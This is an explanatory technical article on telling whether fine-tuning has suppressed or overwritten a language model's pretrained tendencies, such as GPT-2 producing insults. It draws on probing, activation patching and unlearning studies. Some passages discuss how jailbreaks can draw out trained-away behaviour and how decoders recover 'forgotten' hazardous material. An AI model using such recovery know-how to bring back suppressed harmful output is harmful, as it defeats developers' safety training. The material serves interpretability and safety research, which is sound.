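# How to tell whether fine-tuning has suppressed or overwritten a language model's pretrained tendencies

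## Base models, fine-tuning and the tools for looking inside a network

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next piece across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples or rewards, which produces a tuned model. A base model has tendencies, or dispositions to produce certain kinds of output on certain kinds of input, and some of these usually stop showing after fine-tuning. The network may have lost the tendency, or it may still have it while something else keeps it out of the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer what a trained network computes, have built tools that can help determine which has happened.

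GPT-2 medium is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the prompt "You are such a piece of", it supplies an obscenity and then repeats the whole insult. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it against toxic text. Their tuned model continues the same prompt with "work" and then praises the other person's work. The obscenity is no longer the most likely next word, but it is still among the top five.

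The text alone cannot show what fine-tuning changed. Part of the network may still promote the obscenity as strongly as before while a later part cancels its effect, or training may have weakened the part that promotes it. Either change could produce the same polite continuation and even the same five candidates in the same order. Trying more prompts helps, but nobody can try them all. The distinction mattered to Lee and colleagues for a practical reason, which is that people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that draw out of a tuned model the behaviour its developers trained it to avoid.

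### From base model to tuned model

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Pretraining runs the network on real text, measures how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to raise that probability. Web text contains many insults, so a network that predicts it well must be able to predict insults.

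Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining procedure to examples of the behaviour developers want, such as questions with good answers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which about 1,000 curated examples were enough to turn a base model into one that follows instructions. The tuned model has the same layers as the base model, and they are the same size, so each weight in one model has a counterpart in the other. Most of the comparisons between base and tuned models rely on this.

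Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the model answers with judgements. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a separate reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise, in the notation of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is on average

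r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here r is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a change of variables turns the objective into a loss that developers can compute straight from the pairs of answers:

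loss = −log sigmoid( β log P − β log N )

P is the tuned model's probability for the preferred answer divided by the reference model's probability for it, and N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 when β is 0.1. If the rejected answers are insults, the loss falls whenever they become less likely relative to the polite alternatives.

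These objectives depend only on the probabilities of the model's outputs. Even the penalty for moving away from the reference model is calculated from probabilities, not weights. Training can make any weight change that lowers the loss, whether it erases whatever produced the insults or adds a small correction later in the network, and the objectives do not explicitly favour either. So developers cannot tell which of the two happened just from knowing how they trained the model.

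### Layers that add to a running vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 medium), and then works on these vectors in a stack of layers (24 in GPT-2 medium). Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that for a vector x, leaving out some rescaling,

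x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

where Attention(x) also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding compares the stream with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and it gives every token a score, or logit. A further function, the softmax, exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities.

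Because layers can only add, information stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain attention heads and MLP neurons do this, clearing space for others to use. In the same way, layer 12 could add a push towards an insult and layer 20 an equal push away from it. The final sum would contain neither, but the first push would still be intact at layer 15.

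### Keys and values

The MLP deserves a closer look, since a simple identity breaks its output into pieces that researchers can inspect one at a time:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The sum runs over the layer's neurons, 4,096 of them in GPT-2 medium. Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, both of which are weights and don't change with the input. The function σ, which is not the sigmoid in the DPO loss, lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero or something close to it. If the stream x points in a similar direction to kᵢ, the activation mᵢ is large. The neuron adds vᵢ multiplied by mᵢ, so it adds almost nothing when x and kᵢ don't point in similar directions.

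*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed this way of reading the MLP, in which keys detect patterns in the text so far and values make particular next words more likely. In the paper's illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours "while". Other keys in the model studied respond to patterns as shallow as the word "substitutes" at the end of the text, or to topics as broad as television shows.

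Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used the softmax to work out how a value vector affects the output, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. If e_w is the stored vector of a token w, adding mᵢvᵢ to the stream multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by exp(mᵢ · (e_w · vᵢ)). The product e_w · vᵢ is a static score, which anyone can calculate from the weights without running the model, while the activation mᵢ depends on the input. If an obscene word has a static score of 2, an activation of 0.5 multiplies its unnormalised probability by e, roughly 2.7, and an activation of zero leaves it unchanged. A negative static score makes the word less likely instead. Researchers can sort the whole vocabulary by static score to list the words that a value vector promotes, and the list often has an obvious theme.

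This counts only the direct effect. The neuron's output also feeds into later layers and may affect what they compute. Projecting a value vector onto the vocabulary also assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one, an assumption that Geva, Schuster and colleagues called naive. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) explains that newer models use a function called SwiGLU, which multiplies the activation by a second product of the input with a set of weights. The identity still holds, but mᵢ can now be clearly negative, in which case the neuron lowers the scores of the words that its value vector would otherwise promote.

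Researchers can use the identity to look for what fine-tuning changed in the insult example. If a few value vectors promote obscene words, researchers can compare those vectors and their keys between the base and tuned models. If both are the same, they can run the two models on the same prompt and compare the activations, which may still differ because the residual stream reaching that layer differs.

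### Tools that read the network

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's tools into observational and interventional ones. Observational tools read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, without changing them. They show what information is present. Interventional tools change an activation and measure the effect on the output, which shows what information the network uses. Information can be present without being used, and much of the argument about suppressed tendencies is about that difference.

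A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. To build one for insults, a researcher collects texts labelled "insulting" or "not insulting", runs the model on them, saves the residual stream at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the saved vectors. The probe's accuracy on new texts measures how easily a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property, but not whether the model uses the property, a limitation that Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. The classifier may also be learning the task itself instead of reading the property off the activations. One check is to train a second probe on scrambled labels, which it can only memorise, and see how much better the first one does.

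The **logit lens** applies the unembedding, which normally runs only after the last layer, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives the probabilities the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Researchers use it to track a word, such as the obscenity in the example, through the layers. Lincroft and colleagues caution that a word that ranks first halfway through may drop in rank later, and that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word.

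A **sparse autoencoder** is a small second network meant to break a language model's activations into recognisable parts. Networks seem to store more properties than they have dimensions by letting the directions for them overlap, which researchers call superposition, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions weighted by z. Training penalises poor reconstructions and large numbers of non-zero entries in z, and does not change the language model. Each learned direction is a candidate feature, meaning that it may stand for a recognisable property, and z records which features are active on a given input and how strongly. Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language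 Models*, say the method is convenient because it needs only unlabelled activations. Ye and colleagues are more sceptical and raise the possibility that the autoencoder produces features the language model does not have. A variant called the crosscoder learns one set of features for two models together, such as a base model and its tuned version.

### Tools that intervene

In **ablation**, a researcher disables a component of the network and measures how the network's behavior changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's activations with zeros, and mean ablation replaces them with their average over many texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer mean ablation because zero has no special meaning to a network. Both methods are imprecise because an activation carries many pieces of information at once (the language of the text,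 its topic, the fact that it is a statement about a place), and ablation removes them all. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it was. In some networks, when one attention head is disabled, a previously idle backup head takes over part of its work.

**Activation patching** replaces activations in one run with activations from another, which lets the researcher choose what information to change. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while pasting in the saved activations at one layer, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this layer by layer shows where the network handles the identity of the landmark. Pasting from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where it handles the language. Because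 a base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, the method also works between them. The researcher can run both on the insulting prompt and paste an activation from the base model into the tuned one.

Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain it. Running only one of these tests can miss components that the other would find. If the behaviour needs two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but breaking either one stops the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect.

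Ordinary patching can also hide a component's effect, because a change to one component affects everything after it. Suppose component A makes an insult more likely, and component B responds to A's output by making the insult less likely. Patching A then changes the final output only by the difference between the two effects, which may be tiny. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen target and holds the rest fixed, so a researcher can measure A's direct effect on the output without B's response.

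## What it means for a tendency to be suppressed or overwritten

When a base model completes "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity, some parts of the network drive that output. We call these parts the producer. They may be a few MLP neurons or be spread over many layers.

A tendency is suppressed if its producer survives but something else in the network keeps the tendency from showing. This can happen in three ways. If the tendency is inhibited, the producer still fires, but a later part of the network, the inhibitor, cancels its effect. If it is bypassed, earlier layers have changed and the producer no longer receives the input that activates it. If it is outcompeted, the producer fires and nothing cancels it, but training has strengthened a competing output so much that the model produces that output instead.

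A tendency is overwritten if fine-tuning has changed the part of the network that produces it, so that undoing changes elsewhere does not bring the tendency back.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, began with a similar list of what fine-tuning might do to an unwanted capability. It might add a minimal transformation (a "wrapper"), such as a negation, on top of a capability that otherwise stays intact, delete the capability, or amplify the use of another capability that also suits the input. In the terms used here, a negation would be an inhibitor, deletion would be overwriting, and amplification would leave the old capability outcompeted. Their list has no separate entry for bypassing, but it needs one because a producer that has stopped firing gives quite different results on internal tests.

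### Four changes with the same result

A toy model makes the differences concrete. Its numbers are only an illustration and come from no real network. Suppose that the producer is a single neuron. On the insulting prompt its activation is 2, and its value vector adds 2 to the obscenity's score per unit of activation, so it contributes +4. The polite alternative has a score of 1. The margin in favour of the obscenity is 4 − 1 = +3, and if these are the only two candidates, the softmax gives the obscenity a probability of

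1 / (1 + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.95

Fine-tuning then brings the margin down to −1, which makes the probability 0.27. Any one of four changes would be enough.

| State | What fine-tuning changed | Margin | Producer's activation | Margin after undoing changes outside the producer | Margin after patching in the base activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | nothing | 4 − 1 = +3 | 2 | +3 | +3 |
| Inhibited | a later component adds −4 | 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 | 2 | +3 | −1 |
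| Bypassed | earlier layers change, so the activation falls to 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Outcompeted | the rival's score rises to 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 2 | +3 | −1 |
| Overwritten | the value per unit falls to 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Reading the activation identifies only the bypassed model. Patching in the base model's activation also changes only the bypassed model, since the other three already have an activation of 2. Undoing whatever changed outside the producer is the test that separates the overwritten model from the three suppressed ones.

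The inhibited and overwritten models give the same results on both reading and patching, so an active trigger feature does not show whether the tendency was inhibited or its value vector was overwritten. If a neuron in a polite model still responds at full strength to insulting prompts, a later layer may be cancelling its effect, or the neuron may be the only remaining part of a mechanism that no longer pushes the output towards anything.

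In the toy model, suppression would be easy to tell from overwriting, because the neuron's static score for the obscenity is 2 in the inhibited model and 0 in the overwritten one. In a real network, the tendency may depend on thousands of neurons, and static scores leave out their effects through later layers. Removing the inhibitor would also distinguish the two cases, but the researcher has to find it first, and failing to find one does not show that none exists.

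The result also depends on what the researcher patches. The last column of the table assumes that the researcher patches in only the activation, 2, and that the contribution is then computed with the tuned model's own value vector. Patching in the layer's whole output would bring in the base model's +4. This would raise the margin to +3 in the overwritten model too, even though that model can no longer produce the +4 itself.

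In the bypassed model, fine-tuning could have silenced the neuron by changing the earlier layers, as assumed in the table, or by changing the neuron's key vector. The key is part of the producer, so changing it counts as overwriting. Reading and patching the activation can't distinguish these cases, because the activation is 0 in both and patching restores the insult in both. Resetting only the earlier layers to their base weights does distinguish them, because the neuron fires again if the change was in those layers and stays silent if it was in the key.

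The models may answer differently on other prompts. If a jailbreak raises the producer's activation from 2 to 3, the margin in the outcompeted model becomes 6 − 5 = +1 and the obscenity's probability rises to 0.73. The same happens in the inhibited model if the inhibitor always subtracts 4. But if the inhibitor subtracts 2 for every unit of the producer's activation, it cancels the increase and the margin stays at −1, as it does in the overwritten model. A tuned model that resists a jailbreak may therefore have lost the tendency, or it may have an inhibitor whose effect grows with the producer's activation.

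### Degrees and mixtures

Fine-tuning usually adjusts a great many weights at once, so it can make several of these changes together. Suppose that it lowers the producer's activation to 1.5 and its value per unit to 1, adds an inhibitor worth −1, and raises the rival's score to 1.5. The margin is again −1:

1.5 × 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −1

Removing the inhibitor raises the margin only to 0, a probability of 0.5. Undoing every change outside the producer raises it to 2 × 1 − 1 = +1, a probability of 0.73. The base model's margin is +3, a probability of 0.95. Fine-tuning lowered the margin by 4 points and undoing these changes restores 2 of them, so one could call this tendency half suppressed and half overwritten.

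Even that split depends on the order of the repairs, because the activation is multiplied by the value. Restoring the value per unit to 2 recovers 2 points if done last but only 1.5 if done first, which leaves 2.5 for the changes outside the producer. Anyone who calls a tendency "mostly suppressed" should therefore explain how they measured it.

### Tendencies, abilities and facts

The overwritten model in the table can still recognise an insult, because its neuron responds to insulting prompts as it did before, but it no longer has any tendency to write one. This combination is probably common, since a model that never insults anyone still has to recognise insults to reply to them sensibly. Handfield and Bird point out in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that a person can likewise be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke.

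Jain and colleagues define a capability precisely, and their definition is about ability in this sense. They divide an input into a part that identifies which capability to use and a part that holds the data to use it on. In a request to count the letter "a" in "banana", the instruction to count "a" identifies the capability and "banana" is the data. A capability is a function f from data to answers. A model M with L layers possesses it if, for every input x that calls for it, there is some layer l, no later than L, where

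Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

Here x_d is the data part of the input, and Read_l is a linear readout of the activations at layer l. The definition applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as we can say an 8-bit adder performs addition only over 8-bit numbers.

A capability counts as present if it can be read out at any layer, so a model can have a capability that never affects its output. A linear probe is one such readout. If a probe detects insults in a tuned model, that is evidence that the model can recognise them, but it doesn't test whether the model has a tendency to write them.

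A tendency is how often a model does something, such as produce insults, whereas a fact is something the model can get right or wrong. A model can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France in an answer, a translation or a deliberate lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the philosophers Manley and Wasserman define all dispositions by frequency. In their view, an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which it is struck, and a larger proportion means a stronger disposition. Their critics object that there are infinitely many such cases and no obvious way to weigh them. Measuring how often a model produces insults raises the same difficulty, because the rate depends on which prompts the researcher chose.

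Much of the work on whether training removes something from a model deals with facts, which are easy to score. In several of the benchmarks reviewed in *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), something counts as "forgotten" once the model stops giving the reference answer to questions about it. A method that passes such a test may still leave a tendency in place, and a finding that facts survive fine-tuning does not show that tendencies do.

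### Why "removed" needs a model that never learned

To judge whether a tendency is gone or still there, researchers need a never-taught reference, a comparison model trained in the same way but without the material that gave rise to the tendency. Without this reference, they can conclude little from the tendency's absence from the model's output or from an active feature associated with it.

Yoon and colleagues build their definition of machine unlearning on such a model. Let D be the training data and F the part of it to be forgotten. Unlearning is exact if the updated model is statistically the same as a model trained from scratch on D without F. The definition compares probability distributions because training involves random choices, and two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so a looser version requires only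 that

Dist( updated model, model retrained without F ) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of the distance between the two distributions, and τ is the tolerance. One popular choice comes from differential privacy. It requires that for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[updated ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one model than under the other.

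By this standard, the right score on questions about the forgotten material isn't always zero, because a retrained model may still answer some of them correctly from the same information elsewhere in the data. A tuned model that refuses them all scores zero but behaves quite unlike the retrained one. Similarly, a model that has seen obscenities only in dictionaries and court reports might still give the obscene word a probability of, say, 0.05. If a tuned model gives it 0.0001, well below that reference, this would suggest that the tuned model is actively suppressing the word, and hasn't merely lost the pretrained tendency to produce it.

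Comparison with a never-taught model is just as important for internal tests. If a probe finds a direction for insults in the tuned model, but finds one that works equally well in the never-taught model, the result is not evidence that anything survived from pretraining on insults. Yoon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to recovery. If a little harmless fine-tuning brings back what a model had supposedly forgotten, this is evidence that the model had retained some of it only if a model retrained without that material does not recover it in the same way.

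For most pretrained tendencies, though, nobody can build the ideal reference. It requires a precise definition of F, and hostile language appears throughout web text and ranges from slurs to sarcasm. Someone would have to decide what counts as an insult, and retraining a large model without that material would be very expensive. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes as long as researchers state them openly, such as a smaller retraining study or the last checkpoint saved before F appeared in the training data. The checkpoint is little help with insults, which are in the data from the start of pretraining.

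"Overwritten" is therefore a weaker claim than "removed". It compares the tuned model with the base model, which researchers often have, and concerns only the producer. The overwritten toy model still has a neuron that responds to insults, while a model that was never taught the tendency might not have one. Yoon and colleagues also use "suppression" differently, to mean methods that aim to make chosen outputs less likely. Such a method could leave a tendency inhibited, bypassed, outcompeted or overwritten.

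### Whether a network can mask its own tendency

A developer can also filter the output without changing the weights. The model clearly keeps its tendency to insult, because the filter is not part of it. A trained inhibitor is part of the network, so it is less clear that the network as a whole still has the tendency. Philosophers have a similar debate about whether a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. C. B. Martin's counterexample is a live wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is disposed to conduct when touched, but it never would. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird added the case of a fragile glass in protective packing, which Johnston calls a mask and Bird calls an antidote. The glass stays fragile, but the packing blocks the process that leads from striking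 to breaking. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, describes an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug at the first provocation, it removes his irascibility, as a fink would. If he bites his tongue, he stays irascible and only masks it. A network's weights do not change while it produces text, so a trained inhibitor is closer to biting one's tongue than to taking the drug.

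Sungho Choi denies that a thing can mask or fink its own disposition from within, and Handfield and Bird agree. They imagine Joon, who is lactose intolerant and mixes the enzyme lactase into his milk, and Jim, whose body makes its own lactase. Joon is still lactose intolerant when he drinks the mixture, but nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant too and that his own lactase masks it. They also stress the need to specify which object has the disposition. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but that disposition is absent from the larger system that includes the pile, boron rods and a fail-safe that drops the rods in when radiation rises. By that reasoning, a network with a reliable trained inhibitor has no tendency to insult, although one of its parts still pushes towards insults. Michael Fara accepts some masks from within, such as milk in the stomach before an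 acidic meal, but Handfield and Bird report that even he thinks a relatively permanent change removes the disposition. A trained inhibitor is relatively permanent, since it lasts until someone changes the weights again.

Randolph Clarke argues, against Choi, that something within an object can mask one of its dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Lauren Ashwell among Choi's critics. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, retells Clarke's example of a boyhood game of American football in which he got past the defenders and then dropped the ball. On Clarke's view, he was able to score, but his own disposition to drop the ball masked that ability. Choi replies that aluminium would then be disposed to rust, with its oxide skin as the mask, and healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky. Kittle thinks these cases differ from Clarke's in the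 circumstances and in the strength of the dispositions. A bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, but in ordinary air it cannot be disposed both to fly nearly every time and to fall nearly every time. A player can be disposed both to score and to drop the ball if he does each only some of the time. Handfield and Bird also find opposed dispositions much less implausible when they are probabilistic, as a language model's dispositions usually are. A model that writes the obscenity with probability 0.27 can have a weak tendency to insult alongside a stronger one to be polite.

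Both camps can agree on what happens inside such a model and disagree only about whether to attribute the tendency to the whole network. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) wondered whether talk of masks was just a style of book-keeping. "Suppressed", as defined here, is a claim about the parts of a network, so it can be true on either view. Choi's aluminium is still a useful warning, because layers may cancel one another's contributions all the time, in base models as well as tuned ones, and it would be absurd to call every cancelled contribution a suppressed tendency. Handfield and Bird ask what justifies singling out one part of a thing as the part that fixes its dispositions. For fine-tuning, we can use the base model to justify the choice, because the producer is whatever drove the insults there. A neuron only adds a vector to the residual stream, and later layers may have to turn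 that vector into words. If those layers helped drive the insults, they are part of the producer too, and a researcher who finds the neuron unchanged still has to check whether they respond to it as they did in the base model.

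## Is the tendency still computed inside the network?

A natural first test of a tuned model is to check whether the features that produced the old output are still active when the model no longer produces that output. As in the toy model, a positive result shows how far into the network the old computation still runs, but it can't by itself distinguish suppression from overwriting.

The weakest evidence of this kind is that a researcher can decode the property from the tuned model's activations. The evidence is stronger if the property is as easy to decode as it was in the base model, and easier than in a control model that never learned it. The strongest evidence is that the activations still have their old effect when a researcher feeds them into the layers that used to turn them into output.

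### Decoding the property

Linear probes can easily decode toxicity from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues trained one to separate toxic from non-toxic text, using GPT-2 medium's last-layer residual stream averaged over all positions. They used the probe mainly to find weights that promote toxic words, keeping the 128 MLP value vectors closest to it in direction. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) trained similar probes on four models. Each probe classified more than 91% of held-out texts correctly and projected mostly to toxic words.

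These accuracies show that the models can recognise toxic text, which a polite model has to do too. The prompt "You are such a piece of" is itself hostile, so a toxicity probe would probably respond to it in any competent model.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* gets more out of its probes by using them to compare each neuron before and after DPO:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before − mᵢvᵢ after) · w / ‖w‖

Here w is the probe's direction, mᵢ is the neuron's activation, and vᵢ is its value vector. The activation is averaged over 20 generated tokens per prompt. A positive Δᵢ means the neuron pushes the stream towards toxicity less than it used to. Because the formula multiplies activation by value, it cannot show which of them changed. In the toy model, either silencing the neuron or erasing its value vector removes a contribution of 4.

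### When the prompt supplies the concept

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) presents a hard case for probes. In a well-known psychology experiment, people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using 136 prompts across 17 concept categories, including weapons, self-harm, politics and copyrighted material. Each prompt had five versions. For example, "Describe an arctic environment" appeared by itself, with a request to include a white bear, with an instruction not to mention one, with an instruction not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and with an instruction not to mention flowers. The researchers trained a probe for each concept at every layer and excluded answers in which the model broke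 the ban.

With activations averaged over all token positions, the probes' mean score at layer 1 was 0.79 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.76 when it asked for the concept, and 0.16 when it left the concept out. The high score for the forbidding prompt is weak evidence that a forbidden concept stays active, because that prompt contains the words "white bear", the average includes those tokens, and one layer of processing has hardly changed them. With only the last token, the largest gap between forbidding the concept and leaving it out was 0.67 against 0.39, at layer 3, and it shrank in the deeper layers.

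The version with the arctic mammal was meant to address this problem by never naming the bear. The probes still scored up to 0.53 higher than on prompts without the concept, with the largest gap at layer 32, the last one. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT gave peaks of similar size. So the probes are not just detecting the words. But the prompt still describes the bear, and a model that understands "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" will represent the bear with or without the ban. A better control would mention the bear in passing, without asking for it or banning it. If the probes scored just as high there, the ban would not be raising the scores. The closest condition in the study is the request to include the bear, which generally gave higher scores than the ban across models and averaging methods.

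Ramnauth and Scassellati also looked for signs that the model uses the forbidden concept. Certain attention heads, most clearly one in layer 14, attended more to the concept's words under a ban than under a request to include them, although average attention was slightly lower. On average, banning the concept did not reliably draw more attention to those words than banning something unrelated (p = 0.55). The model used the concept's words in 48.3% of answers when asked to, in 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention them, and in none when the prompt forbade them. Answers written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to the plain prompt (effect size 0.23). When self-harm was forbidden, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The forbidden concept could be influencing these answers, or they could be a reasonable response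 to a prompt that has just raised the subject. Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational and leave open what role these representations play.

Even with a perfect control, this study would not directly test fine-tuning, because it uses the same weights in all five conditions and never compares a base model with a tuned one. An instruction also has to put the concept into the context to forbid it, while training leaves no such text behind. The study is still a useful warning, because fine-tuning experiments that use hostile prompts can have the same flaw. One way to avoid it would be to use harmless-looking prompts that the base model happens to continue with an insult, and compare them with similar prompts that it continues politely. A probe that tells these apart would be detecting something about the coming output, not just the text so far.

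### Comparing with a model that never learned

Experiments on image classifiers show how misleading a probe can be without a comparison network that was never taught the forgotten material. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made networks forget whole classes of images. They then froze each network's features, trained a new linear classifier on them using the full dataset, including the forgotten classes, and measured its accuracy on those classes. They did the same for the original network and for one trained from scratch without those classes. The table gives some of the results. With their own classifiers, all the networks except the original scored below 1% on the forgotten classes.

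| Network | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-100, 1 class forgotten | Probe accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Trained on random labels for the forgotten classes | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| Trained to raise its error on the forgotten classes (NegGrad+) | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Never taught the forgotten classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |

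On CIFAR-100, a network never trained on the class reached 85%, so the 79% for random labels doesn't show that anything survived. Features learned for distinguishing other classes often work well enough for a class that was absent from training. The Tiny-ImageNet results are better evidence of survival. A network trained without the 20 classes reached only 30%, so the 58% for random labels probably reflects something left over from the original training.

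Gao and colleagues trace most of the forgetting to the final classifier. In the original network, each class has a weight vector that points in the same direction as the average features of its images. After unlearning, the features of the forgotten class still cluster together, but the weight vector no longer matches them. For an idealised network with fixed features, they prove that raising the error on a class makes its weight vector point in exactly the opposite direction from the class average. In most cases, applying the unlearning methods to the final classifier alone brought accuracy on the forgotten classes close to zero. If the step that turns features into an answer counts as part of the producer, unlearning has overwritten part of the producer, even though a probe on the features detects almost no damage.

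Something similar is possible in language models, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Let R be the final residual stream and W the unembedding matrix, so that the logits are WR plus a constant vector. Suppose that for some direction v, every entry of Wv is the same number. Moving R along v then raises every token's logit equally, and the softmax cancels the change. The network could store a forgotten answer along v and the output would never reveal it. More generally, let ε be the largest difference between an entry of Wv and the best-fitting constant. If S is the sensitive answer and Z the output token, then, given the context,

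information about S in Z ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

information about S in R ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

where μ is how far the answer shifts R along v on average, τ² is the variance of unrelated noise in that direction, which the proof takes to be Gaussian, and N(μ) measures the spread of μ and equals its variance if μ is Gaussian too. If that variance is three times the noise, R carries at least ½ log 4 ≈ 0.69 nats about the answer, which is one bit. With ε = 0, the output token carries none. The unembedding fixes ε and the earlier layers fix the spread of μ, so the first bound can be zero while the second is as large as one likes. This proves that hidden information and silent output can coexist. It doesn't show that fine-tuning produces them.

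Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder on the activations at each layer, starting from the model's own unembedding. They used 80% of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. The decoder has to write out an answer in words, which is harder than picking one from a list. One question, from a set based on BBC news stories, is in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the forgotten answers less likely, Llama-2-7B answers 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 still produces the correct answer, 2005. Decoders also recovered material about invented authors and hazardous biology that the models no longer gave in their answers. They recovered much of this material from models unlearned with RMU, a method that had performed well when its developers tested it with linear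 probes on multiple-choice questions.

Reisizadeh and colleagues compare these decoders against the original model, but they report none trained on a model that was never taught the material. The results for image classifiers make this a serious gap. In the test with invented authors, the material to be forgotten is 400 questions about 20 people, so a decoder may have trained on several facts about an author before being tested on another. Some of what it recovers could come from that training.

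### Putting the original activations back

The main objection to even a well-controlled probe is that the network may not use the information the probe decodes. Because the researcher trains the probe, it may rely on a pattern that no later layer responds to. Activation patching avoids much of this problem by using the network's own layers instead of a trained classifier.

An early experiment of this kind on unlearning came from Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn familiar concepts such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, ten per model, with DPO and with a method that raises the error on the target text. The change could be in any of three places: the MLP activations mᵢ, which they call coefficients; the value vectors vᵢ; or the outputs of the attention heads. They restored each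 of these to its original state, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the logits moved back:

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

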